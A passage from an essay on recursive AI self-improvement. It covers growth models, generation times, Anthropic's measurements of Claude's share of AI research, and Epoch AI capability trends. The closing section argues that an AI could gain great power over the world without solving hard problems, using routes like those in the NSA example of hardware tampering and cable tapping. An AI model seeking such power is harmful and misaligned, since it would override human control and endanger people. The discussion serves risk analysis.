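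A later version of Naam's model starts with a designer of intelligence 1 that can build an AI of intelligence 2. If every AI gets the same time and begins its design from scratch, the square law gives successive intelligences of 2, 2.83, 3.36 and 3.67, levelling off at 4. But if each AI builds on the previous one's work, the same law gives 2, 3.16, 4.41 and 5.72, and intelligence keeps rising by about 1.5 units a generation. The ceiling therefore comes from making each AI start from scratch, which a real developer would have no reason to do.

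### How long each generation takes

Taken literally, the bottom row of the table implies infinitely many steps in five years. The philosopher Toby Ord examines what such a result would require. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation that many economists use:

rate of growth of A = k × Aᵖ

Here A is the AI's capability, k is a constant and p measures how strongly capability feeds back into progress. When p is 1, A grows exponentially. When p is greater than 1, A reaches infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. The two-number model gives the same kind of equation if A instead stands for the speed of research, with p = 2 − log r/log s. In the last three rows of the table, p is then about 0.3, 1 and 1.24.

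In the equation, improvement is continuous, but each new AI has to be designed, trained and tested before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum above zero, only a finite number of generations fit in before any given date. Each adds a finite amount to A, however large, so A can't reach infinity in a finite time.

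For a singularity to occur, the generation times must shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total, and the gains must add up without limit. In one of Ord's examples, A grows by an enormous and increasing factor each generation, but there is no singularity, because generation n takes 1/n units of time and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... has no finite total. Another example shows that the gains can be small. Generation n adds only 1/n to A, but there is a singularity because generation n takes 1/n¹·⁰¹ units of time, and these times have a finite total.

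The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described the best-known example in 1985. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. In practice, a chip factory takes time to build however fast its designers think, which limits how short each doubling can get.

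With a minimum generation time of three months, the first seven steps in the bottom row of the table are unchanged and take just under four years. After that, the AI gains four steps a year. Ord thinks something like this is plausible, with accelerating progress, then fast but steady exponential growth, and finally a plateau. Even a tenfold speed-up with no further acceleration would produce a decade's worth of progress each year.

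Complexity theory bears on only some of the possible reasons for a plateau. Ord lists several ceilings that an AI could hit:

- Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments and could not predict some chaotic systems.
- The energy and matter within reach limit how much computing anyone can do.
- The best possible silicon chip may fall well short of what physics allows.
- The best possible neural network may fall well short of the best possible program.
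- The AI may lack data from which to learn some skills.
- Flaws in the first AI may stop the process early.

These ceilings could be far apart. A new kind of chip would raise the hardware ceiling without making any NP-hard problem easier, while a better learning method might help even if chips stopped improving. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) expects the laws of physics to rule out a true singularity, but notes that today's computers are far enough from physical limits to leave room for an enormous change. He thinks the most likely obstacle is that people will choose not to go ahead.

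### AI's share of AI research

Anthropic has tried to measure how far this loop has progressed. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the company rates its research tasks from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4 the AI "leads", completing most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1 per cent of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. It led or collaborated on more than 90 per cent, and none of the work had reached AL5.

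The figures come from internal records, such as messages between staff. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard way to measure how much of the work AI leads, and that AI systems may be poor judges of work that AI produced.

The share of the work that AI does also differs from the resulting gain in speed. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people took as long as before over the rest, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. If AI did 90 per cent instantly, research would go ten times as fast. Automating the last few tasks can therefore speed up research more than automating all the earlier ones.

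Estimates of how much AI speeds up research are modest. In April 2026 Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* put the speed-up at about 1.55 times for Anthropic's staff, with low confidence, and argued that 4 was far too high. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The evaluation group METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey, because the sample was small and people find it hard to judge such effects. METR also warned that AI could speed up research a great deal before fully automating it.

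### Epoch AI's trend

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capability index. Since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, the best score has risen in a nearly straight line by about 14 points a year. Non-reasoning models had gained 6 points a year. In mid-2026 the leading models scored between 161 and 163, close to the 14-point trend.

These numbers allow a very rough estimate for the two-number model. The best score rose by about 25 points between September 2024 and April 2026. If AI gave researchers no help at the start and made them 1.55 times as fast by the end, each 14-point step multiplied research speed by about 1.28. Companies also greatly increased spending on computers and staff over the same period. If those resources doubled every year and the pace of progress stayed steady, each step must have taken about 2.6 times as much work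 as the one before.

On those figures, r was about twice s, and AI's help alone would not have kept progress going at the same rate. But the estimate averages over a period when AI did little research by itself. Claude's share of the work grew from almost nothing to a quarter in the following months, so s may now be much larger, but nobody has published the measurements needed to check.

The shape of the trend also depends on the scale, so the same progress can look linear on one chart and exponential on another. Chess ratings are logarithms of a player's odds of winning, so a program whose rating rises in a straight line improves its odds exponentially. Epoch AI likewise takes the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete half the time, so that progress looks roughly like a straight line. The time horizon itself has been doubling about every four months,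 according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

None of this shows where a ceiling is. In the usual equation for growth that levels off, something at 5 per cent of its ceiling grows only 5 per cent more slowly than it would with no ceiling. Epoch AI's scores are too uncertain to reveal such a small difference, since the margins for the leading models of mid-2026 are about six points wide, or nearly half a year's progress. The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because its data show no sign of one. That is decent evidence against a ceiling just ahead, but the data would look the same today if the ceiling were a few years away.

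A test also stops measuring progress once AI reaches the maximum score, even if AI keeps improving. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which an AI must reproduce the results of published research. Scores rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to the maximum fifteen months later. Conversely, Ord argues that the time horizon could rise to infinity if an AI became perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, even if the AI still lacked creativity or learned slowly.

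More measurements of the same kind would not settle whether growth ends in a singularity. Ord explains that the answer depends on the whole future relationship between capability and progress, and slow progress now can speed up later. He suggests asking companies to report their generation times, which would at least show how quickly the loop is shortening. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance that an AI will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 per cent. If Clark is right, researchers may soon be able to measure r and s directly.

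### Does gaining power require solving a hard problem?

An AI could be unable to solve many problems and still gain great power over the world. Max H expects that even a superintelligence couldn't break some ciphers, but questions whether that would matter. Someone's bitcoin key might be unbreakable, but that wouldn't protect its owner from an AI that could take them apart atom by atom.

*Complexity no Bar to AI* gives a less exotic example. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the US National Security Agency often obtained secrets without solving the hard mathematical problems that protected them, such as factoring large numbers. It intercepted computers in the post and added hardware to them, tapped fibre-optic cables, and exploited a weakness in a standard method for generating random numbers.

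The opposite view is that every route to such power includes some hard step that nobody can avoid. Max H concedes that a machine for taking things apart atom by atom might be intractable to design, and considers people's success in designing engines and processors only weak evidence that it isn't. A critic in the same discussion adds that the AI would have to predict how people react to its plans. As with the pinball, prediction matters much less if the AI can watch what happens and adjust.

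The argument is strongest where opponents choose the obstacles. A government with its own advanced AI could look for weaknesses and remove them, and could protect its most important systems with ciphers that have no known shortcut. The attacker would then face hard instances that rarely occur in nature. For this to work, the defenders would also have to close easier routes, including bribery, faulty software and tampering with equipment before it arrives.

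I find the first answer more convincing. An AI could gain "great power" in many ways. Anyone arguing for a limit would have to explain why all of them contain a hard instance, and nobody has. People came to dominate other animals without finding a fast method for any NP-hard problem. Such power wouldn't necessarily let an AI do whatever it liked with matter, though. Specifying an arbitrary pattern of isotopes in a single cubic metre of quartz takes 2.7 × 10²⁸ bits, whereas Max H suggests that an AI only slightly more capable than people might rearrange most of the visible universe arbitrarily.
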